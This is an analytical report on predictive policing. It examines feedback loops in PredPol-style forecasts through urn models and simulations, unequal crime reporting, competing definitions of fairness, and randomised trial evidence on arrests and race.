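Supporters of person-based policing point to a different approach, focused deterrence. Police, prosecutors, social workers and respected local people meet members of a violent group. They warn that the next shooting by any member will lead to enforcement against the whole group, and they offer help with work, housing or drug treatment to anyone who wants to leave. Members know that they are on the list, why, and how to get off it.

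In Boston, where police developed the method in the 1990s, an evaluation linked it to a 63% fall in youth homicides. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that youth gun homicides fell faster in Boston than elsewhere, but they thought the numbers were too small for firm conclusions. The R Street Institute cites a systematic review of two dozen evaluations, most of which found clear reductions in violence.

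That is better evidence than exists for any secret list, but none of those evaluations was a randomised trial, and the stronger designs showed smaller effects. Saunders and colleagues add that police and community members chose the people by hand, not with a predictive model, and that the studies almost always measured crime in the whole community. The studies therefore don't show whether an algorithm would have found the right people, or what happened to those who attended the meetings.

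Critics of police lists object to bad scores and also to the danger that a police visit can create for the person listed. Chicago officers went to the home of Robert McDaniel, a man with a thin criminal record, to tell him that he was on the list and might be shot. McDaniel later told The Verge that neighbours took the visit as a sign that he was informing for the police, and gunmen shot him on two later occasions. Nobody can prove that the visit caused the shootings, but officers who give such warnings should consider who might see them.

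Help can also come from outside the police. Monica Bhatt and colleagues reported in 2024 on a randomised trial in Chicago in which community organisations offered men at high risk an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy. The programme, READI, recruited its 2,456 participants through an algorithm, through outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods, and among men leaving jail or prison. The control group had 11 shooting or homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months, so both the people and the software had identified men in real danger.

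READI did not significantly reduce the study's main measure, which combined three kinds of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but this was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Men referred by outreach workers had 79% fewer such arrests and 43% fewer shooting and homicide victimisations, and both results remained significant after the same correction. The reductions were largest among referred men whom the algorithm also rated as high risk.

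## How can patrols and crime data reinforce each other?

PredPol's formula came from the study of earthquakes, but police records are collected differently from earthquake records. As *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out, seismographs are everywhere, so they register an earthquake wherever it happens. Police can watch only a few places at a time, and they find more offences in the places they watch. If a force uses those offences to decide where to patrol next, it creates a feedback loop in which patrols change the crime data and the changed data direct the next patrols.

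Most of what researchers know about this feedback loop comes from mathematical models and simulations. These can show how the loop works and what strengthens it, but each depends on assumptions about what officers do when they reach a place.

### One officer and two areas

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, models the loop as an urn of coloured balls. A precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn holds one red ball for every recorded crime in A and one black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each morning the force draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the area of that colour. The force adds another ball of that colour only if the officer discovers a crime there. The share of red balls is therefore both the force's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

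The assumptions favour the police, because the officer discovers crimes at the true rate in each area and has no prejudice against either. The only flaw in the data is that the area without the officer has no recorded crimes that day, since residents never call the police.

Suppose the two areas have the same amount of crime, with a 10% chance of discovering a crime on any visit, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. By chance, the officer makes the first discovery in A. The urn now holds two red balls and one black, so the officer goes to A two days in three. Because a visit to either area is equally likely to uncover a crime, two in every three discoveries will come from A, and the new records will appear to confirm that A has twice as much crime.

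The same thing happens at any other split. If 70% of the balls are red, the next ball added has a 70% chance of being red, so on average the share stays at 70% and doesn't drift back towards half. Chance still changes it, but by less as the urn fills. The first new ball changes the share by 17 percentage points, while one more ball in an urn of a thousand changes it by less than a tenth of a point. The share eventually settles at a value that depends mostly on the early draws.

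That final value is random, and its spread depends on how many balls of each colour the urn starts with. With one of each, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, the final share is typically within about 11 points of 50%. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because officers used to patrol A more, it will end up about 60% red, give or take five points. However long the force continues, it will not learn from its records that the two areas are the same.

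Now suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. When the officer divides the days equally, A provides 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.11), or 47.6%, of the new records. That is A's correct share of crime, but the force then cuts A's visits to match, which reduces A's records further. Even if A starts with 90% of the visits, it provides only 89.1% of the new records. A's share of the new records is always slightly lower than its share of the visits, so its share of the visits keeps shrinking. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B.

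In the urn model, the difference in crime between A and B affects patrols twice, because B yields more records per visit and those extra records then bring B more visits. Matching patrols to crime would mean sending the officer to A on 47.6% of days, but in the model that share falls to zero.

The model can take a very long time to reach its long-run result, though. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, its average path reaches 60% black only after the officer has discovered about 14,000 crimes, and reaching 90% would take trillions. So where two areas are nearly alike, the proof is little guide to what would happen within a few years. The split changes faster when the crime rates are further apart, or when the software drops old records, because each new record then carries more weight.

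### Oakland's two busiest areas

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with figures from Oakland, California. They set the starting numbers of balls to the drug incidents that police had recorded in the two areas with the most, 609 and 379. For the true crime rates, they used estimates of drug use based on a health survey, 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second. Because PredPol uses only a limited history of crime data, they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day.

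If patrols were proportional to these rates (3.69 and 2.82), the first area would receive 56.7% of them. When the urn contained only discovered incidents, the first area ended up with all the patrols.

Most crime databases also contain reported incidents, which arrive from both areas whether or not the officer is there. Suppose the force gives discovered and reported incidents equal weight, and x is the share of patrols in the first area. The weighted records added each day are then:

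- first area: 0.5 × 3.69 × x from the officer, plus 0.5 × 3.69 from residents
- second area: 0.5 × 2.82 × (1 − x) from the officer, plus 0.5 × 2.82 from residents

The split stops changing when the first area's share of these new records equals x, which happens at about 60% (2.95 of the day's 4.93 records). The table gives the final share for other weights, calculated from the paper's formula. The last column compares the busiest area with a randomly chosen one, which had an estimated 2.36 incidents a day but only seven on record.

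| Weight on discovered incidents | Busiest area's share against the second busiest | Busiest area's share against a random area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (matches the crime rates) | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 99% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues conclude that reported incidents weaken the loop but can't remove it. They say the error is small only if the force largely ignores discovered incidents or if the areas have similar crime rates, in which case there is little reason to forecast. The error is smaller than that conclusion suggests. When reported and discovered incidents are weighted equally, the busiest area gets three to five percentage points too many patrols, which is probably less than the error in most crime estimates. The distortion becomes serious when nearly all the records come from officers.

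A forecast's place in the table therefore depends heavily on the type of crime. A burglary forecast belongs near the top because victims report nearly all the burglaries that police know about, while a drug possession forecast belongs near the bottom. The calculation also assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate everywhere. If they don't, the reports will draw patrols to the wrong places.

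PredPol in Los Angeles marked the 20 highest-ranked boxes in a division for patrol, rather than assigning patrols by lottery. When such a rule chooses between two areas, the one with more crime receives every patrol from the first day, even if the data are perfect. Concentrated patrols alone are therefore not evidence of a feedback loop. The loop causes harm later, if crime grows in the neglected area but the ranking doesn't change because no police are there to discover it.

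### Discarding part of what officers find

If officers spend 90% of their time in one of two areas with equal crime, they will find 90% of their crimes there. Ensign and colleagues propose dropping 90% of the incidents discovered in that area from the data, and 10% of those discovered in the other. Out of 100 discoveries, the force would then keep nine of the 90 from the first area and nine of the ten from the second, correctly showing equal crime in both.

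In the urn model, the force does this by drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new record only if the colours differ. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview.

The remedy also gives the right answer for Oakland. Suppose the officer spends 80% of days in the busiest area and 20% in the second busiest. The officer discovers an average of 2.95 incidents a day in the first and 0.56 in the second, so the first area's share would be 84%. If the force discards 80% of the first figure and 20% of the second, it keeps 0.59 and 0.45, and the first area's share falls to 56.7%. The force should discard only incidents the officer discovered, since reported incidents don't depend on where the officer went.

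Ensign and colleagues tested the remedy on PredPol's published formula as well as on the urn. Each simulated day, the program re-estimated its model from the past 180 days of incidents and chose an area at random, weighted by the forecast. They simulated a full year 300 times. Without the remedy, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right split. With it, they were still noisy but moved around the right split. A police force could apply the remedy to a vendor's software without access to the code, because the remedy only filters the data going in.

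However, this method discards a lot of data. In the Oakland example, it keeps only about 30% of the discoveries when the officer spends 80% of days in the first area, and fewer than 2% when the officer spends 99% of days there. Even at the correct split, it discards about half. This would make forecasts for 150-metre boxes much less reliable, because few crimes happen in any one box.

The force also needs to know which incidents its officers discovered and how often they visited each place. Los Angeles police could not supply consistent figures on patrol time when their inspector general reviewed PredPol. Weighting cannot correct the data for a place that officers never visit, because there are no discovered incidents there to weight. Software that always marks the top 20 boxes on the map leaves most of a city unvisited.

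The remedy corrects for how often officers visit an area, but not for what they do there. If officers search more people per visit in one area, the adjusted records will still show more drug crime there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may fail when discoveries and reports don't follow the true crime rates. They also expect technical difficulties when there are many areas and the chance of a visit to any one of them is tiny.

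They also observe that if the officer went to an area picked at random each day, with every area equally likely, the records would converge on the true rates without any correction. A force could therefore take the simpler approach of sending a small share of its patrols to random places and estimating crime rates from those alone, but these patrols would mostly go to quiet streets.

### Drug policing in Oakland

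The Oakland figures came from an earlier study, *To predict and serve?* (2016), by the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac. They wanted to compare police records with the crimes that actually happen. This is normally impossible because no complete list of crimes exists, but a large national health survey includes questions about drug use. Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics, applied the survey's 2011 rates of drug use to it, and estimated the number of drug users in each square of a grid.

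Estimated drug use was spread across the city and varied mainly with population density. Drug arrests in 2010, however, were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were not white and had low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it marked each square. It mostly marked places that already had many drug records. Black residents would have experienced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in each group. The algorithm repeated a pattern already in the records, without any feedback.

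To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran the year again and added 20% to the crimes observed in each marked square, assuming that officers look for offences when they patrol. The added crimes went into the data for later forecasts. Over the year, the gap between predicted crime in marked and unmarked squares grew compared with the first run. The size of this effect depends on the 20%, which Lum and Isaac chose for illustration. Unlike in the urn, the effect is also limited, because even a square marked every day can never have more than 20% above its original number of records. The simulation therefore shows that patrols can make a forecast more lopsided, but not that the forecast would come to concentrate on a single area.

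Critics raised three main objections, and Lum replied to them in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016). The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a research organisation where both authors worked, published the FAQs.

One objection was that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered that the Oakland data were crime reports too, including incidents that led to no arrest, and that reports from the public also vary between neighbourhoods. Lum was right about the data but did not address the difference between drug possession, which officers mostly discover, and burglary, which victims mostly report.

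Critics also argued that a map of where drug users live is a poor map of drug crime, because people don't always use drugs at home. Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs. The survey estimate is still a weak guide to the other 35%, because dealers may gather on particular streets. That could explain some of the concentration of arrests, though a 200-fold difference is hard to explain this way alone.

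The most serious objection to Lum and Isaac's study was that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study used no actual PredPol predictions. Lum and Isaac had chosen drugs because they were the only offence for which an independent survey allowed a comparison, and HRDAG described the argument as a general one about uncorrected police records. Isaac's doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), adds that the company's position had not always been so clear. In emails that journalists obtained, a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict for San Francisco's police.

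The Oakland study is good evidence of what would happen if a police force used its drug records to direct patrols. It provides little evidence about software that uses only burglary and car theft data, like the software tested in PredPol's Los Angeles trial.

### Hot spots from random data

The loop can start without biased historical data. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) tested PredPol's formula on crimes scattered at random over a grid of 1,600 equally dangerous cells. The simulated police recorded 30% of crimes in an ordinary cell and a larger share in cells with higher forecasts, as if more officers had gone there. Each day, the model used the new records for the next day's forecast.

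By day 48 the cells had split into two groups, one with many recorded crimes and one with few, although actual crime was still random and even. The split was visible by day 10. In the first days, some cells had a few more crimes than others by chance, which brought them more police and more recorded crimes. The model kept predicting high crime in those cells after the chance cluster had passed.

Two other versions of the simulation show that the loop forms only when patrols substantially affect how many crimes are recorded. When the police recorded no extra crimes in response to the forecast, no hot spots formed, and the model correctly treated the random crimes as background. The cells also did not separate when a patrol added only a little to the share of crimes recorded.

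Semsar and colleagues, who ran the Baltimore simulation, dispute the claim that PredPol's model caused the hot spots. As they describe the experiment, police went only to the ten highest-ranked areas, so a shortage of officers could have produced hot spots even if the model had ranked every area the same. They also point out that the researchers removed the hot spots by changing the data, not the model, which suggests the model was not the cause.

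The first criticism does not fit the published method, because Chapman and colleagues describe no limit of ten areas. The extra recording rose gradually with the forecast, from nothing in cells two standard deviations below the average to the maximum in cells two standard deviations above it. But this rule has a similar weakness. It compares cells with one another, so some receive the maximum even when their forecasts barely differ. A force that sent extra officers only where the forecast was clearly higher might not have set off the loop.

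The second criticism is stronger, and Chapman and colleagues largely agree with it. They write that the loop comes from sending police where the model recommends, and that algorithms are not inherently biased against groups of people. They tested only one forecasting model and didn't compare it with an ordinary crime map, so the study can't show that a formula based on aftershocks is more prone to the loop than a simpler method.

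It is also unclear how far the result applies to real towns. One version of the simulation had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in each cell. Plainfield, the New Jersey town where The Markup checked PredPol's forecasts, recorded little more than one relevant crime a day. When Chapman and colleagues used realistic numbers based on police data from the London borough of Hackney, the loop was weaker. But recorded crimes in that test had little relationship to the true ones, so they considered it inconclusive.

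### Baltimore: 300 days in eight settings

In their Baltimore study, Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's formula with crime density maps based on either one month of crime or at least a year, a comparison Chapman and colleagues did not make. Officers deployed using PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings.

The simulation also measured how unevenly each method spread officers across neighbourhoods. It used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every neighbourhood has the same number of officers and close to 1 if one neighbourhood has nearly all of them. These are the results, in numbers of settings out of eight:

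| | PredPol | Map of a year or more | Map of one month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most even on average over 300 days | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Least even on average | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Unevenness grew during the simulation | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Accuracy fell during the simulation | 5 | 3 | 6 |

PredPol therefore started out better and got worse more consistently. A map based on a long period changed least, because a few weeks of new records make little difference to a year of old ones. The one-month map was the worst on most measures, and many forces make their hot spot maps from recent crimes. Replacing forecasting software with such a map would not remove the feedback loop.

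The link between evenness and accuracy comes partly from how the simulation defines detection. One officer in a neighbourhood detects 50% of its crimes, two detect 75% and three detect 87.5%, while a sixth adds less than two percentage points. Under this rule, methods that concentrate officers in a few places will almost always detect fewer crimes. In a real neighbourhood, one officer would not detect half of all burglaries, and a sixth officer might still be useful.

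Unexpectedly, in most settings that used all types of crime, White neighbourhoods received a growing share of officers as the simulation went on. Most of the neighbourhoods that PredPol over-policed, giving them a larger share of officers than their share of crime, were White, such as Mount Vernon and Canton. When the researchers used only aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods instead, probably because White neighbourhoods had a much smaller share of assaults than of all crime.

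Patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, but Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations, so the drift sometimes narrowed the racial gap, at least for a while. Semsar and colleagues suggest that the gap could have reopened in the other direction if the simulation had run for longer. Unlike in the two-area urn, the loop did not grow steadily, because changes in the crimes that residents reported sometimes drew patrols elsewhere.

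The study is more realistic than the urn, but several features limit what it can establish:

- The eight settings use the same city and the same 300 days of crime, so they are not eight independent tests.
- The simulation treats Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes. If the records already reflected uneven policing, so would the measure of accuracy.
- On the first day each method knew about every crime in the records for the previous year. From then on it learned only about crimes that officers detected or residents reported. Some of the early change may come from this sudden loss of information.
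- Four of the settings left out reports from residents altogether. In the other four, residents reported 40% of crimes in every neighbourhood and for every offence.

When the researchers changed the reporting rate to 20% and 60%, PredPol generally remained the most accurate and most even method on average. The speed of the feedback loop was less stable. Across all the reporting rates, the one-month map got worse fastest on two of the four measures, and PredPol did on the other two.

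### What if patrols prevent crime?

In all of these simulations, patrols find crime but never prevent it. The same is true of the policing example in *FairSense* (2025), a method for testing how automated systems affect fairness over time. The example generates all the crimes in advance and makes those near forecast hot spots more likely to be discovered. In the randomised trials of hot spots policing, however, extra police attention reduced crime by about a tenth. Semsar and colleagues list the failure to model prevention among their study's limitations.

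In the urn model, when all the records come from officers, every patrol still ends up in B even if patrols deter crime. Suppose patrols prevent a tenth of crime in both areas, so the rate falls from 10% to 9% in A and from 11% to 9.9% in B. Officers still record more crime per visit in B, and they still record none in an area they don't visit.

For crimes that victims report, deterrence can reverse the loop. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 burglaries and victims report 41 of them. Extra patrols prevent 11, and victims report the same share of the remaining 89, so police record about 36. The next forecast will be lower, and the software will tend to send the patrols elsewhere. Police would have to record 46% of the remaining burglaries to keep the count at 41, which is unlikely because patrols rarely come across a burglary in progress.

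Patrols can increase recorded drug possession even while reducing actual offending. Suppose police normally record one of every 100 offences. If extra patrols prevent 11 and officers record three of the other 89 because they search more people, the records triple while offending falls. The forecast then rises, and police send more patrols. In general, the loop reinforces itself when patrols raise the share of crimes recorded by more than enough to offset the crimes they prevent.

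Isaac cites a study by Steven Levitt of 26 large American cities, in which 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.5% rise in the share of household thefts that victims reported. If the same 10% increase in police reduced theft by 3%, as the studies of Buenos Aires and London suggest, recorded thefts would fall by about 1.5%. With the weakest deterrence, closer to what the Essex patrols showed, the rise in reporting would roughly cancel out the fall in theft.

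Even with no deterrence, that loop would soon fade. An extra 10% of patrols would bring 1.5% more records, which would bring 1.5% more patrols and then only 0.2% more records, so patrols would rise by about 12% in total. In the urn, 10% more visits bring 10% more records, so the extra patrols persist. This comparison assumes that patrols follow records in proportion. Under a top-20 rule, a small increase in records could move a box onto the list and raise its patrol time from almost nothing to half an hour a day.

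Even if police redeploy as crime data change, they can end up chasing burglary around a city. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) simulates burglars who avoid the police and police who respond to slightly old data. Patrols suppress one hot spot, but another forms elsewhere before they arrive. When police instead stayed where the hot spots had been at the start, average crime fell to about 1.2 in the model's units, but hot spots persisted in new places. When police continuously recalculated the best deployment from complete data, which no force has, average crime fell to 0.92 and the hot spots disappeared.

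The models may also overstate how much crime patrols uncover. In Bogotá's experiment, patrol time on the chosen streets almost doubled without an increase in arrests. But police can find far more of some offences when they decide to look for them. Isaac reports that arrests for possessing marijuana in public in New York rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police changed their enforcement strategy. A force that included those arrests in its forecasts would have sent officers back to the places where it had chosen to enforce the law.

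### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

PredPol's founders tested part of the argument using real patrols from the Los Angeles trial in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Officers in the trial received boxes from either the algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random each day. About twice as many arrests took place inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but total arrests in each division were the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days.

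More crime also happened in the algorithm's boxes, so the researchers compared arrests with the number of crimes:

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that officers made more arrests in the boxes the algorithm selected because more crime occurred there, not because the forecast made them stricter.

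However, the trial could hardly have produced a feedback loop. The algorithm used only data on burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, not arrests. Officers also switched between the two kinds of map at random, so neither map directed patrols for long. They patrolled both kinds of box, so the comparison doesn't measure how many more offences they record in a patrolled place than in an unpatrolled one, which the simulations have to assume.

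Brantingham and colleagues accept that a loop may be possible with crimes that the public reports, but they argue that it would lead police towards places where residents are calling for help. But if a force used arrests or discretionary offences, or added personal information, they write that "pessimism may be warranted". PredPol's founders and its critics nearly agree on this point, because the loop in the urn model also becomes dangerous when officers' own discoveries dominate the records.

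Lists of people can create a similar loop. Los Angeles police counted recent contacts with officers when they scored people for their list of chronic offenders. Being on the list could lead to more contacts, and those contacts could keep the person on it.

### How a force could measure its own loop

The European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warns that bias can grow when an algorithm's results become the data for its next version. It recommends that users assess systems such as predictive policing before introducing them and regularly afterwards. A police force could make this assessment without knowing the true amount of crime. It could send patrols to a random half of the boxes its software marks and, in both halves, count the incidents that the public reports separately from those that officers discover.

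If patrols reduce reported burglaries and officers discover few extra incidents, the loop corrects itself, and the bigger risk is moving patrols away too soon. If total records rise in the patrolled half, the force needs to remove the incidents officers discovered, or give them less weight, before making the next forecast. The test would need many boxes, because most have no crime on a given day, and would have to be run separately for each type of offence.

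## Does place forecasting treat neighbourhoods and racial groups unfairly?

A forecast can be unfair even without a feedback loop, but people mean different things by "unfair". Some want equal patrols per resident, whatever the crime rate. Computer scientists call this demographic parity when they apply it to racial groups. Others want patrols in proportion to crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* uses this standard, under which an area with 30% of the crime should get 30% of the police. A third standard is equal accuracy, meaning that the software misses crimes and raises false alarms equally often in every neighbourhood. A fourth is an equal burden of stops, searches and arrests. *FiSH* (2021) proposes a method for choosing fairer hot spots because patrols bring more stop and frisk, so if most hot spots are in minority areas, minorities bear most of the inconvenience.

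### Two neighbourhoods with different crime rates

Suppose neighbourhoods A and B each have 100 blocks and the same number of residents. Next week, 30 blocks in A and 10 in B will have a robbery. The police can patrol 40 blocks, and their software marks these:

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks that will have a robbery | 30 | 10 |
| Of these, marked for patrol | 18 | 6 |
| Blocks that won't have a robbery | 70 | 90 |
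| Of these, marked for patrol | 7 | 9 |
| Total marked | 25 | 15 |

In both neighbourhoods, the software marks 60% of the blocks that will have a robbery and 10% of those that won't, so by that measure it is equally accurate in each. By another measure it is less accurate in B, where only 40% of the marked blocks will have a robbery, compared with 72% in A. Residents of B could fairly complain that most of their patrols go to blocks where no robbery will happen. The software also doesn't divide patrols equally per resident, which would mean 20 marked blocks in each neighbourhood, or in proportion to crime, which would mean 30 in A and 10 in B.

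The burden depends on what officers do. If they stop the same number of people on every patrol, an equal burden requires 20 patrols in each neighbourhood. If they stop twice as many people per patrol in A, it requires about 13 patrols in A and 27 in B.

A perfect forecast would not remove the conflict. It would mark 30 blocks in A and 10 in B, in proportion to crime and with equal accuracy in both, but residents of A would see three times as many patrols. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, note more generally that even a model that never makes a mistake fails demographic parity when the true rates differ between groups. Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, write that, provably, the usual definitions of group fairness generally can't all hold at once. The standards would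 agree if A and B had the same amount of crime and officers behaved the same way in both.

A law-abiding resident of A can also complain that they are more likely to meet the police than an equally law-abiding resident of B, purely because of their neighbours. Group averages miss this difference. If most people in A are Black and most in B are white, the difference is also racial.

### Leaving race out of the model

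PredPol argued that leaving race and other demographic data out of its model "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found with other systems. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup for *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) that the data came from victims, who are likely to file a report after a burglary or car theft. This is a reasonable answer to critics concerned about drug arrests.

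However, leaving out race does not guarantee equal treatment. Wu and colleagues call this approach "unawareness" and point out that other inputs can stand in for race. In a segregated city, a person's address reveals a good deal about their race.

Police also did not always use the software as its makers intended. The Markup reports that the automatic feed of incidents included some that officers had recorded themselves, and that four forces used PredPol to forecast drug crime. One of them, in Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug forecasts. Police there arrested Black people for cannabis possession at twice the rate of white people. MacDonald said the company advised against forecasting offences that depend on officers' discretion but left the decision to the police. Piscataway's police chief did not recall this advice.

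### Districts that report less crime

Forecasts based only on victims' reports would still be skewed if victims in some places were less likely to call the police. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá to measure how large this distortion could be. The share of respondents who said they had been victims of crime in the past half-year ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 urban districts, and the share of victims who said they had told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

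In the district of Usaquén, 18% of people had been victims of crime, the highest rate in the city, but only 13% of victims reported the crime, the lowest rate. In the district of Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of them reported it. Usaquén therefore had about 40% more victims per resident than Kennedy, but police records would show about 55% more victims per resident in Kennedy.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime that matched each district's victimisation rate, then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its reporting rate. They trained one self-exciting model, similar to PredPol's, on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day for 189 days, each model selected the 50 one-kilometre squares where it predicted the most crime, about 6% of the city. The researchers repeated the whole process 50 times.

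The model trained on every crime gave each district about the right number of hot spots. The model trained on reported crime gave Usaquén only 20% of the hot spots it should have had and gave Kennedy 126%. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed on average 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy to be marked as a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crime produced much the same errors, so they came from the data and not from PredPol's type of formula.

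Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate roughly corrected the number of hot spots in many districts but often put them in the wrong squares. Suppose ten crimes happen in a square in Usaquén. At a 13% reporting rate, the police may easily hear of none, one or three of them, and dividing by 0.13 turns those counts into estimates of zero, 8 or 23 crimes. The correction multiplies chance variation along with real differences in crime. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a full correction would need a reliable reporting rate for every square, which no survey can provide.

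The study is a simulation in which patrols neither prevent crime nor change how many people report it. The survey recorded where victims lived, so the researchers had to assume that the crimes happened there too. The simulation's squares have about 43 times the area of PredPol's boxes. Still, the study shows that using only victim-reported data does not guarantee that districts are treated fairly when reporting rates differ as much as they did in Bogotá.

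### Who loses from uneven reporting?

Akpinar and colleagues did not find that the errors consistently hurt the poor. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while Kennedy, which received too many hot spots, is mostly working and lower class. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, had a below-average reporting rate of 17%. But in a more recent national survey, Bogotá's richest residents were twice as likely to report a crime as its poorest.

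In the United States, Black and Latino victims of violence are more likely to report it than white victims, according to Bureau of Justice Statistics figures cited by The Markup. People earning at least $50,000 a year reported crimes 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less. Forecasts trained on those reports would lean modestly towards poorer neighbourhoods. If the 12% is a relative difference, a poor area would have about 14% more recorded crime than a rich area with the same amount of actual crime.

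Crime reporting can also fall sharply. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in Milwaukee, where residents of Black neighbourhoods became far less likely to call the police after news broke of officers' violence against an unarmed Black man. A forecast trained on reports from the following months would have marked fewer boxes there, even if crime had not fallen.

Some newer work tries to detect these gaps. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) groups areas with similar crime records and looks for those whose records diverge from their peers'. According to the paper, a divergence is not an estimate of missing crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) builds under-reporting into the forecast, but cannot distinguish crimes that victims never reported from crimes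 that police never recorded, because police rarely release the data needed to do so.

### Would officers do better without the software?

An experiment in Colombia in September 2025 suggests that officers make the same mistake as the software. González, De Martini and colleagues (2026) tested police captains, who usually decide where patrols go, and described the experiment in a preliminary draft, *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*. An earlier draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025), reports that the experiment included 182 captains with an average of 14 years' experience.

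The captains saw the number of crime reports from two invented neighbourhoods and the chance that a crime in each would be reported, and they earned money for naming the one with more crime. In one example, neighbourhood A has 120 reports and a 75% reporting rate, while B has 100 reports and a 50% rate, so A had 160 crimes and B had 200. When the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, captains were right 77% of the time. When it had less crime, so that they needed to adjust for reporting, they were right 41% of the time, worse than chance.

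When viewing the reporting rates was optional, more than a third of the captains didn't look at them. The researchers also gave some captains advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates. Captains who ignored reporting rates tended to override this advice when they disagreed with it, and to follow a different algorithm that also ignored the rates. In the version where an area's reporting rate rose after a captain picked it, many kept picking the same area.

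The neighbourhoods were abstract, and real captains know things about their areas that are not in the data. Still, a police force that replaced its software with officers reading the same reports would probably keep the distortion, and if a force corrected its software, commanders might ignore it.

### Arrests by race in the Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence on race comes from the trial in which chance decided each day whether Los Angeles officers received PredPol's boxes or a crime analyst's. Brantingham and colleagues compared the race of everyone arrested in the three divisions on the two kinds of day. The table gives each group's share of arrests of Black, Latino and white people, calculated from their counts:

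| Division | Boxes from | Black | Latino | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foothill | Analyst | 11.5% | 68.9% | 19.6% |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 10.8% | 69.2% | 20.0% |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 14.9% | 57.4% | 27.6% |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 14.9% | 57.5% | 27.6% |
| Southwest | Analyst | 66.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 67.3% | 30.0% | 2.7% |

The shares are almost identical, and the overall difference is not significant (p = 0.70). In Southwest, where most arrests of Black people took place, the margin of error on the Black share is about 2.5 percentage points. The trial therefore rules out a large change in the racial mix of arrests across a division.

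It is much less informative about the boxes. Only about 3% of arrests happened inside them on the analysts' days and 6% on the algorithm's days, so even a strong racial skew there would barely show in the division totals. Inside the boxes, officers made 182 arrests of Black people on the algorithm's days and 82 on the analysts' days, compared with 112 and 67 for Latino people and 32 and 20 for white people. The increase was largest for Black people, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant in a test that allows for differences between the divisions (p = 0.40). With so few arrests, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

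The trial also compared one way of choosing hot spots with another, and the analysts worked from the same police records. If both methods sent officers to Black and Latino streets more often than the crime there justified, the comparison would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. This is a large gap, since arrests make up only about 1.6% of the department's roughly 1.5 million yearly contacts with the public. The researchers think it improbable that stops rose while arrests didn't.

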